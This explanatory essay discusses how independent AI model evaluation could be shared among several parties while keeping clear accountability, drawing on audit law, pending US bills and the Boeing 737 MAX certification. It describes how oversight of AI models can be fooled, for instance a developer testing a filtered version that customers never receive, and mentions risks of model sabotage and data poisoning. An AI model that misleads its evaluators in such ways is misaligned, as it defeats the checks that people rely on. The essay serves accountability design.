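# Can AI model evaluation be decentralized without losing accountability?

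## What decentralized evaluation is and what accountability requires

In decentralized evaluation, several independent parties share the work of testing an AI model, which includes setting the tests, running them, checking them and judging the results. It is simpler for the model's developer or a single outside body, such as a government institute, to do all of this alone. Proposals for sharing the work range from private auditors with a public license to open networks that anyone may join and cryptographic methods that let an outsider confirm a test result. Under any of these proposals, if five organizations each do part of an evaluation and the result is wrong, each can blame the other four, and the regulator or customer who relied on the result may find that nobody has to answer for it.

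### Evaluation, audit and assurance

Suppose a developer claims that its model helps with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a defined class of harmful requests, such as requests for code to attack a power grid. Five evaluators, outside parties that test or audit models, will check the claim. An *evaluation* is one or more tests that measure what a model does or can do. Here it means sending the model a large sample of these requests and counting the replies that help.

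An *audit* goes further by checking the developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information as well as tests. In the example, an auditor would want to know whether customers use the same model that the evaluators tested, whether the developer switched on extra filters for the test, and whether the company's own staff had earlier measured a worse rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private audits of the leading developers. It argues that auditors should examine the whole company because a sound test of one model can still give a false picture of the organization that runs it.

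*Assurance* is the confidence that an outsider can justifiably place in a claim after such work. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of it. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Readers who see an AI model described as "audited" should therefore ask how much the auditor had to take on trust.

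### Five jobs that different parties can hold

Evaluation divides into five jobs:

- Setting the test: deciding which requests belong to the harmful class, how to sample them, what counts as helping, and what result would refute the claim.
- Choosing the evaluator: deciding who may do such work at all, and who does it this time.
- Running the test: putting the requests to the model and recording the replies.
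- Checking the run: confirming that the evaluator tested the right model, used the whole test and reported what it found.
- Deciding what follows: ruling whether the result is good enough, and whether the developer may release the model, must repair it or should pay a penalty.

A scheme can spread one of these jobs across many parties without changing who does the others. A developer that writes the test, picks five friendly evaluators to run it and decides which of their reports to publish has decentralized only the running of the test. Another scheme might have dozens of specialists write the questions and one laboratory run them all. Anyone designing or judging a scheme has to examine each job separately, because clear responsibility for one is little evidence of clear responsibility for the others.

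### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens sets out a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional body, and the consequences can be legal or informal, such as bad publicity.

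Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that people often call accountability. Openness alone does not qualify, because publishing a record does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Bovens also discusses what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to establish who was responsible for it. Decentralized evaluation is exposed to this problem because it deliberately involves more contributors.

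Evaluation also involves two accountability relationships, which are easy to confuse. The developer has to answer for its claim about the model, and the evaluator has to answer for its finding about that claim. A scheme may put heavy pressure on developers and still impose no consequences on a careless evaluator.

Bovens's definition yields a short list of questions for any scheme:

- Who, by name, answers for each of the five jobs, and who answers for the result as a whole?
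- To whom must that party explain itself?
- What records must it keep and hand over, and can anyone block their release?
- By what standard does the forum judge, and does it have the skill and the access to do so?
- What consequences can the forum impose, and on whom?

### How evaluation works now

Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found participation concentrated among a few developers. Evaluators worked under one-off confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Most could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can, while a few had early or privileged access. They depended on the developer's goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding. Developers' reports on new models were uneven, and some did not name the outside evaluators. Most assessments covered a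 system at only one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them.

Some evaluations went deeper. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at level 1. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. But judged by Bovens's questions, the ordinary evaluation contract provides little accountability. The developer under evaluation is best placed to impose consequences on the evaluator, because it can refuse access next time. The people who rely on the findings usually cannot read the contract.

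Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to convene an independent committee of its own board by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. Of the dated commitments, this committee is the closest to a forum, but it sits inside the company.

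The word "voluntary" needs qualifying, because developers may have less freedom in practice than the law suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

Two state laws and a federal bill would strengthen the legal basis for outside evaluation. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first such state mandate. California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent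 verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that the agency designates for their expertise. The digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists duties for the agency and the IVOs but none for developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would require annual audits of large developers. It would also require those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a federally licensed IVO for ongoing assessment.

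The FRONTIER Act had not become law as of early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. In late August one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a revised version. Hashim and colleagues note that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, had not formally signed on to the revision, though he and Trahan were still talking. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January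 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Four families of proposals

Federated evaluation sends the model to many sites, each of which tests it on its own data and returns only the results. Ten hospitals, for example, could each measure how well a diagnostic model performs on their own patients without any patient records leaving the hospital. Each site runs the test and also partly sets it, because its data supply some of the questions. A coordinator typically still picks the sites and combines the results. The coordinator cannot see the data behind each site's results, so checking the run is harder than with a single evaluator.

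In a licensing scheme, a public authority decides which private organizations may evaluate models, and the developer hires one of them. Where no single organization has all the skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several form a consortium or that one subcontract parts of the work. Licensing thus splits the choice of evaluator between the authority and the developer, and spreads the running of evaluations and some of the checking across firms. It can also spread the setting of benchmarks and methods, as in the US House of Representatives bill, which would have each license applicant submit its own for approval. The developer and the state still mainly decide what to do about the results.

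Open evaluation networks require no license. Anyone who accepts the network's rules can contribute questions, run tests or repeat someone else's, and the results go onto a shared record. Participants therefore share the work of setting, running and checking tests, and open entry largely replaces the selection of evaluators. Each participant's errors are exposed to many potential critics, which is an advantage over a confidential contract. But participants who lose standing under one pseudonym can return under another, and nobody can summon them to explain their work. Bovens's point about openness also applies fully here, because nobody is obliged to inspect the shared record.

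Cryptographic and hardware tools can let many outsiders confirm a test that only one party ran. Ordinarily, anyone who wants to confirm a test has to trust the evaluator or get access to the model. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a model or test set in advance without revealing it, so outsiders can detect a later substitution. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its inputs. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor, can attest which program ran inside it. None of these tools improves the design of the test. Even a flawless proof that a model refused 3,000 badly chosen requests shows only how it handled those requests. People also still have to choose the evaluator and act on the result without help from these tools.

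### Reasons to spread the work, and the case for a central evaluator

Expertise is the most practical reason to involve many parties. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A team that can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is unlikely to include the best experts on network intrusion, let alone on emotional dependence. Capacity is a related problem, because models change quickly, each major change may require new tests, and most governments have trouble recruiting and keeping enough specialists.

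A single body that holds all five jobs is also a single point of failure. No other party is in a position to notice what it misses, and anyone who gains influence over it gains influence over every result. Brundage and colleagues argue for mainly private auditing partly to keep power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. Recent politics gives this worry some substance. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in the same month as the accord. A federal evaluator would have answered to the same president before and after that change of tone.

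The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, takes the opposite approach. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the proposed federal bills. A government evaluator does not depend on the developer for future contracts, and a statute can give it a right of access that no private firm could negotiate. Government testing also largely removes the problem of many hands, because if a test was wrong, everyone knows the government ran it.

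The record so far supports this view more than advocates of private auditing tend to allow. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in pre-release tests, and developers then fixed them. Brundage and colleagues report this, and also say that government institutes took part in the collaborations that tried out deeper access. They may still be right to doubt that governments can keep pace, since a few pilots cannot settle whether a state could test every important model. But several of them work at organizations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and readers should weigh their preference for private execution with that in mind. They acknowledge that the main weakness of the private route is that auditors may earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and they cite Enron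 and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds outside auditors failed to stop, as warnings. An auditor of leading AI developers would have few clients, since the White House accord includes only six companies.

In much of this dispute, people are talking about different jobs. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligent audits, while private firms conduct the audits. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on IVOs for testing, but they would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The case for a public body is strongest when it comes to deciding what happens after an evaluation, because only the state can compel a developer to act. There is much less reason for it to set every test, since that job benefits most from a wide range of expertise.

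### Five evaluators and one claim

The difficulty arises even when everyone is honest. Suppose the five evaluators draw requests at random from the harmful class and the model helps with none of them. If the model's true rate of helping were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that it would help with none of *n* independent requests would be 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance drops to 5 percent, a common threshold for statistical evidence, at about 3,000 requests, which the evaluators can split at 600 each.

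One evaluator's 600 clean replies are weak evidence on their own. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce them about 55 percent of the time, and a model at 1 in 500, twice the rate in the claim, would do so about 30 percent of the time. The claim therefore depends on the combined total, which is sound only if all five evaluators used the same definition of helping, tested the same model and actually sent their requests. If one skipped the work and reported a clean result anyway, the other 2,400 requests would still have a 9 percent chance of all coming back clean at the 1-in-1,000 rate, and a reader of the combined figure could not tell that the work had been skipped. Someone therefore has to be accountable for all 3,000 requests, in addition to each evaluator being accountable for its own 600.

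## Naming one party that answers for the whole evaluation

The evaluation can be wrong even if all 3,000 requests go out as planned. Suppose the developer gives the five evaluators a test version of its model with an extra filter that the customers' version lacks. Each evaluator sends its 600 requests, records the replies correctly and finds that the model helped with none. Months later, outsiders discover that the customers' version helps with about 1 in 200 such requests, five times the rate in the developer's claim. Each evaluator's contract covered only its own 600 requests, so nobody was required to compare the two versions.

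Any one evaluator could easily have made the comparison by repeating its 600 requests through an ordinary customer account, with a 95 percent chance of getting at least one helpful reply (1 − 0.995^600). But each evaluator can truthfully say that its own results were right and that nobody had asked it to do more.

### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson examined this problem of many hands in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether that person acted freely.

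Thompson (2014) shows in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that this personal approach can go further than people expect. Much depends on how narrowly one describes the failure. Perhaps no individual caused a massive oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them. In the running case, "the evaluation was wrong" identifies nobody in particular, but "nobody compared the test version with the customers' version" describes an omission that all five evaluators could have foreseen.

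Even so, a fifth of the blame for one omission is not much to hold against anyone. Thompson accepts that an organization's failure can do more harm than its members, taken together, can fairly be blamed for. He proposes naming specific overseers in advance and making them responsible for watching how the work fits together. If the arrangement then fails, everyone knows who should have noticed. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people, though their duties are more precisely defined.

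Software makes the problem worse. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) listed four barriers to accountability, starting with many hands: the others are bugs, blaming the computer, and software companies owning their products without being liable for them. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that these barriers still hinder accountability in machine learning. The developer in the running case could also easily blame a bug by saying the extra filter was a configuration error.

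### The lead auditor

For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer of the kind Thompson had in mind. Specialists may do parts of the work, but a lead auditor takes responsibility for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report. The lead auditor also looks for gaps between the specialists' work. If a developer hires ordinary security testers under a separate contract, for instance, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see those findings too, because testers who look for stolen trade secrets may not look for data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

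The main danger they have in mind is what they call an *abstraction error*: reaching a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company by treating one part of it as if it were enough. They describe four ways in which this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while a riskier one is in use inside the company or with a particular customer.
- The auditor examines one configuration, and customers use another, with different filters, tools or instructions.
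- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the company's internal systems are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without the safeguards.

The running case is an example of the second. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should verify that the system they evaluate, including its configuration, matches the one in use. Splitting an evaluation makes this kind of error more likely, because each specialist sees only a part. Hiring a sixth evaluator to send another 600 requests to the same test version would not have helped.

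To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to consider a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. They concede that assessing a whole company is hard. An evaluation of one narrow claim, as in the running case, does not need to cover all of this. But the lead auditor should still say which version of the model the result covers and what would make the result out of date.

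### The FRONTIER Act's rules on subcontractors and signatures

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would write a similar arrangement into law. Section 5(d) would let an IVO give parts of an assessment to organizations with specialized expertise, but the IVO would remain fully responsible for the assessment and the report. Each subcontractor would also have to meet every obligation that would apply to the IVO for the same work, including the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An organization applying for a license would have to give the regulator a list of its proposed subcontractors and their technical qualifications.

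Under section 5(f), the IVO must report at least every six months. Its "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" signs each report and certifies that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the assessment;
- the IVO is free from conflicts of interest;
- the assessment complied with the federal regulations.

The official's duties continue after the report. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended repairs, and the official then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether they are adequate. The developer must give the regulator the official's name and contact details. If the IVO later concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds, for example because the model has changed, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The regulator can also order a new assessment to reproduce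 the findings. The bill separately requires annual compliance audits, and a lead auditor would sign the results.

These rules clearly specify who answers and to whom, which are two of Bovens's questions. They are less consistent about consequences, since an IVO could lose its license but would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes.

None of the four certifications covers a point that matters in the running case, whether the assessed version is the one in use. That might count as material information, but a signatory who never thought to compare the versions could sign in good faith. A designer who borrows this clause should add a fifth certification in which the official states which version was tested, how the IVO confirmed that customers receive the same one, and the date of that check. The certifications on qualifications and conflicts cover only the IVO, so it would be safer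 to have the official certify the same things about each subcontractor.

### How a lead auditor can fail

Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that a lead auditor may be a front. They want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company under audit, but would let people who recently worked there serve as subcontractors on narrow tasks. A firm with no ties to the company could then put its name on an audit that a conflicted subcontractor had carried out. They do not think this defeats the rule, since fronts are possible without it too. Thompson's work suggests a related worry. When a political leader "takes responsibility" for a failure, the leader usually suffers few consequences, and people often stop looking for whoever made the mistakes. An auditor's signature could have the same effect if the regulator questions only the signatory.

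A lead auditor may also lack the skill to check the specialists. For example, a cybersecurity firm leading the evaluation in the running case may not be able to tell whether a reply about a power grid's control systems would help an attacker. It can still check whether the specialist used the agreed sample, whether the records match the totals, and whether everyone tested the same version. To check the expert judgments, it can pay a second specialist to grade a sample of replies without seeing the first specialist's grades. If the two often disagree, the lead auditor has a reason to investigate, even if it cannot tell which of them is right.

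The remaining problem, which is harder to avoid, is that a lead auditor has power over the scope and the conclusions, part of the power that decentralization was supposed to spread. A lead auditor that wants to please the developer could leave out another auditor's awkward finding. The arrangement still preserves the specialists' separate skills, but they can act as a check on the lead auditor only if they can contradict it openly. Each specialist should therefore sign its own part and have the right to attach a dissent that the lead auditor cannot edit.

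### Do personal signatures make audits better?

Brundage and colleagues see signatures as one guard against fronts, and say that requiring lead auditors to sign has improved results in financial auditing. They cite one study for this, and the wider evidence is less encouraging.

Carcello and Li (2013) examined the first year in which the UK required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they use indirect signs. One is abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that look out of line with the business and may mean that managers are manipulating profits. These fell after the change. Companies were also less likely to meet an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

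Other studies have found much weaker evidence of an effect. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a similar requirement in the Netherlands, using the UK before its own change as a comparison, and detected no substantial change in audit quality. In *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) studied three ways of identifying the partner in Canada over a ten-year period. Only 3 of their 32 main results were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. They also point out that the UK requirement arrived at about the same time as other changes in company law and the 2008 financial crisis, which makes Carcello and Li's result harder to interpret.

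The US audit regulator adopted a weaker rule in December 2015. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in a separate online form, but the partner still signs only the firm's name on the report. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also found increases in several measures when it compared only the years before and after the rule. When it then compared the affected companies with others that the change should not have affected in the same way, the two groups no longer differed significantly on eight of nine measures of quality. Chan Li co-wrote both this paper and the favorable UK study.

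Naming people may also make them defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that, under the US rule, auditors gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and more of these were false alarms. An AI evaluator worried about its reputation might similarly exaggerate weak evidence of danger.

This evidence doesn't settle how a signature would affect AI evaluation. US audit partners already faced frequent lawsuits and close inspection by their regulator, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. AI evaluators face much less of either, so a signature might influence them more. But that is a guess, and a designer should not count on signatures to make anyone more careful. Signatures are more dependable for establishing in advance who must answer questions, which helps even if the signatory works no harder.

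### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when one body keeps formal responsibility and others do most of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. The law allowed it to delegate checks to a Boeing unit whose employees acted on the FAA's behalf. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to this unit 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met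 safety requirements.

The reporting lines were a weak point. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers who dealt with it directly, but under the newer system Boeing selected and managed the people who acted for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of US and foreign regulators, also found signs of undue pressure and recommended that unit members be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

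The FAA also failed to share knowledge among its own staff. During flight testing, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the aircraft's tail much further and operate at lower speeds. According to the inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. As in the running case, some of the people responsible for approval were thinking of a different version from the one that went into service.

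Unlike some other inquiries, a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it. Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of the units that do delegated work and assign its own specialists to advise them. Supervisors who interfere with the members' work face civil penalties. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain findings on critical design features.

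The comparison with AI evaluation is imperfect, because Boeing's unit worked for the company under examination, while a lead auditor is supposed to be independent of it. But specialists who work for a lead auditor can face similar pressure from the firm that pays them, so they need a way to report directly to the regulator that the lead auditor cannot block. The FRONTIER Act only partly provides this. Its duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours appears to extend to subcontractors, but section 5 gives them no express way to take less urgent disagreements with the IVO to the regulator.

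### Assigning responsibility in the running case

Call the five evaluators A to E and make A the lead auditor. A holds a license from a regulator, the developer hires A, and A chooses the other four. One possible allocation of the five jobs is:

| Job | Who does it | Who signs | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | A, with advice from B to E, defines the harmful class, the sample and what counts as helping | A's lead official | The regulator, before testing begins; B to E, by written dissent |
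| Choosing the evaluators | The regulator licenses A; the developer hires A; A chooses B to E | A regulatory official for the license; a developer executive for the contract; A's lead official for the choice of B to E | The regulator can reject a subcontractor; an unsuccessful applicant can appeal a licensing decision |
| Running the test | Each evaluator sends 600 requests | A named person at each evaluator for its own 600; A's lead official for all 3,000 | A can repeat a sample of the others' requests; the regulator can order a new test |
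| Checking the run | A checks the records of B to E and compares the test version with the customers' version; an outside reviewer chosen by the regulator checks A's own 600 | A's lead official; the outside reviewer for its part | B to E can go directly to the regulator, which can demand records from anyone involved |
| Deciding what follows | The developer decides whether to release or repair the model; the regulator decides whether to intervene | A developer executive; a regulatory official | The regulator can challenge the developer's decision; the developer can take the regulator's order to court |

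Under this table, A is responsible for the missing comparison. Its lead official must explain to the regulator why A did not make the comparison or why the comparison did not reveal the filter. B to E answer for their own 600 requests, and for staying silent if they knew that the versions differed. The developer must still answer for supplying a test version with a filter that its customers never had.

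## Deciding who may evaluate: licences, accreditation and oversight

In the arrangement above, evaluator A holds a license, which a regulator can revoke if it finds A careless. Most evaluators of AI models have no license. Without one, A might damage its reputation by failing to compare the two versions, but no official could stop it from signing the next evaluation. The designer of an evaluation system must therefore decide who admits evaluators and whether anyone can later remove them.

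### Five ways to admit an evaluator

Under *open entry*, anyone may evaluate a model if the developer or the network running the tests accepts them. So far, the White House accord works this way because the commitments Stan lists set no qualifications for external auditors.

Under a *voluntary standard*, evaluators agree on rules for their own work and declare that they follow them. Under *accreditation*, an outside specialist body examines the evaluator against a published standard and vouches for its competence. Under *designation*, a public authority keeps a list of evaluators, but unlisted ones may still work. A *licence* is stricter because the law reserves certain work for licence holders.

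| Route | Who can refuse or remove an evaluator | On what ground | What a rejected evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | The developer, or whoever runs the network | Any ground, including an unwelcome finding | Work for anyone else who will accept it |
| Voluntary standard | The group behind the standard, if it checks compliance | Breach of the standard | Any work, but without the group's endorsement |
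| Accreditation | The accreditation body | Failure to meet the published standard | Work for clients who do not ask for accreditation |
| Designation | A public authority | Criteria in a law or regulation | Any work, but without the official title |
| License | A public authority | Criteria in a law or regulation | Only work that the law does not reserve for license holders |

When anyone may evaluate AI models, a developer can still turn away a thorough evaluator from any work that needs the developer's cooperation. Licensing removes this freedom only if the law also requires developers to hire a licensed evaluator. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes every licensed evaluator can hire none of them.

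### Voluntary standards, accreditation and the EU code

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, its access to the model, and the transparency of its work. Such a standard helps evaluators negotiate with developers. If a developer demands a veto over publication, the evaluator can refuse by pointing to a rule that its competitors also accept, and the developer is less likely to find a more compliant evaluator. But the standard gives nobody the power to stop an evaluator that ignores it. The AI Evaluator Forum would be a forum in Bovens's sense only if it also heard complaints and could expel members.

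Accreditation provides more of this oversight. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' *AI management systems* under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. These systems are the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization manages its use or development of AI. The certification body examines the company, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines the certification body and can suspend or withdraw its approval. The general rules for certification bodies, which ISO/IEC 42006 supplements, also bar them from advising a client on the management system they certify.

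This is not the same as accreditation to test models. In the running case, the developer could have a valid certificate and an excellent written testing procedure while the version its customers used helped with 1 in 200 harmful requests. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is closer to the work of evaluators A to E. But laboratories usually seek accreditation for a defined range of tests, using methods they have shown to be reliable. That works well for a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water in much the same way for years, but less well for AI evaluators, who may have to replace a test within months because it is no longer adequate for newer models.

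The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, relies on developers to judge whether an evaluator is qualified. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant risk and experience of testing models, has suitable information security, and agrees to protect confidential business information.

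No public body has to confirm that an evaluator meets these conditions. The developer may also go without an evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. As a fallback, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This gives the Commission some control over the result, but no way to remove a poor evaluator whom developers keep hiring.

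### Admission rules in the three US measures

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory for large developers but creates no body to approve auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from 2028 these auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

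The developer applies these tests when it chooses the auditor. If it chooses badly, the Illinois Attorney General can sue it for a penalty, with a maximum of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This gives the developer a reason to avoid an obviously unqualified auditor, but the law does not stop that auditor from working for other developers.

Latham & Watkins expect qualified candidates to be scarce at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The words "or contracting with" would let an accounting firm get around the shortage by hiring safety experts as subcontractors. The same wording also makes it easy for a firm to meet the competence test only on paper, so a regulator reading the firm's report should check whether those experts had any say in its conclusions.

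California's SB 813 reverses the arrangement by setting up official recognition without making anyone use it. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, leaves the detailed rules for designating IVOs to the state's Government Operations Agency. An applicant must submit:

- its qualifications;
- information showing that it meets the agency's criteria;
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods that it proposes to use;
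- any documents that the agency needs to verify the application.

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether the applicant is independent of the company under assessment, including in its operations and management. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding.

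The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation on broad grounds, including failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The agency must consider these grounds, but the law does not specify when it must remove an IVO. A lenient agency could therefore let a poor evaluator keep its designation without breaking the law.

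California paired SB 813 with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws may help customers and courts recognize a credible auditor. But a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can ignore both the list and the registry.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would use both approaches. Only the ongoing assessment of the largest developers would need a licensed IVO, while annual compliance audits would have nearly the same competence and independence requirements as Illinois's. An applicant for a license would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and how it would keep its methods up to date.

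Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licenses. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the problems listed in the bill, such as a misleading plan, a loss of independence or methods that technology has made obsolete.

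A regulator would find it very hard to conclude honestly that an evaluator's plan will ensure an acceptable level of risk. It can check whether the evaluator knows how to sample requests and grade replies, but it cannot know in advance that these methods will keep risk acceptable in models that do not yet exist. Officials might therefore license nobody, or read the requirement loosely and approve every plausible plan. Under a more workable rule, the regulator would have to find that the methods can detect specified dangers, and would then test them on models with known faults. For example, it could give applicants a model that helps with 1 in 200 harmful requests and see whether they notice.

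The three measures also define independence differently. Suppose an evaluator owns no shares in the developer it is evaluating but earns nearly all its income from other AI companies. It would probably pass the Illinois test, which concerns only financial interests between the developer and the auditor. It might well pass California's too, because those criteria focus mainly on the company under assessment. It could fail under the federal bill, depending on how the regulator defined independence from the industry. A strict definition would give the public more protection but might exclude many of the people who understand the models best. A definition based on current income and shareholdings, with a waiting period for former employees, would exclude fewer of them than a ban on past connections.

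### An auditor of auditors

An admission check shows only what an evaluator could do when it applied, so someone also has to examine its finished evaluations to see whether it does careful work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended formal evaluation of algorithmic auditors and possibly accreditation. The usual model for a permanent "auditor of auditors" is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

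Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. Now a firm must register with the board before it may audit a public company. The board sets auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from such audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least once every three years.

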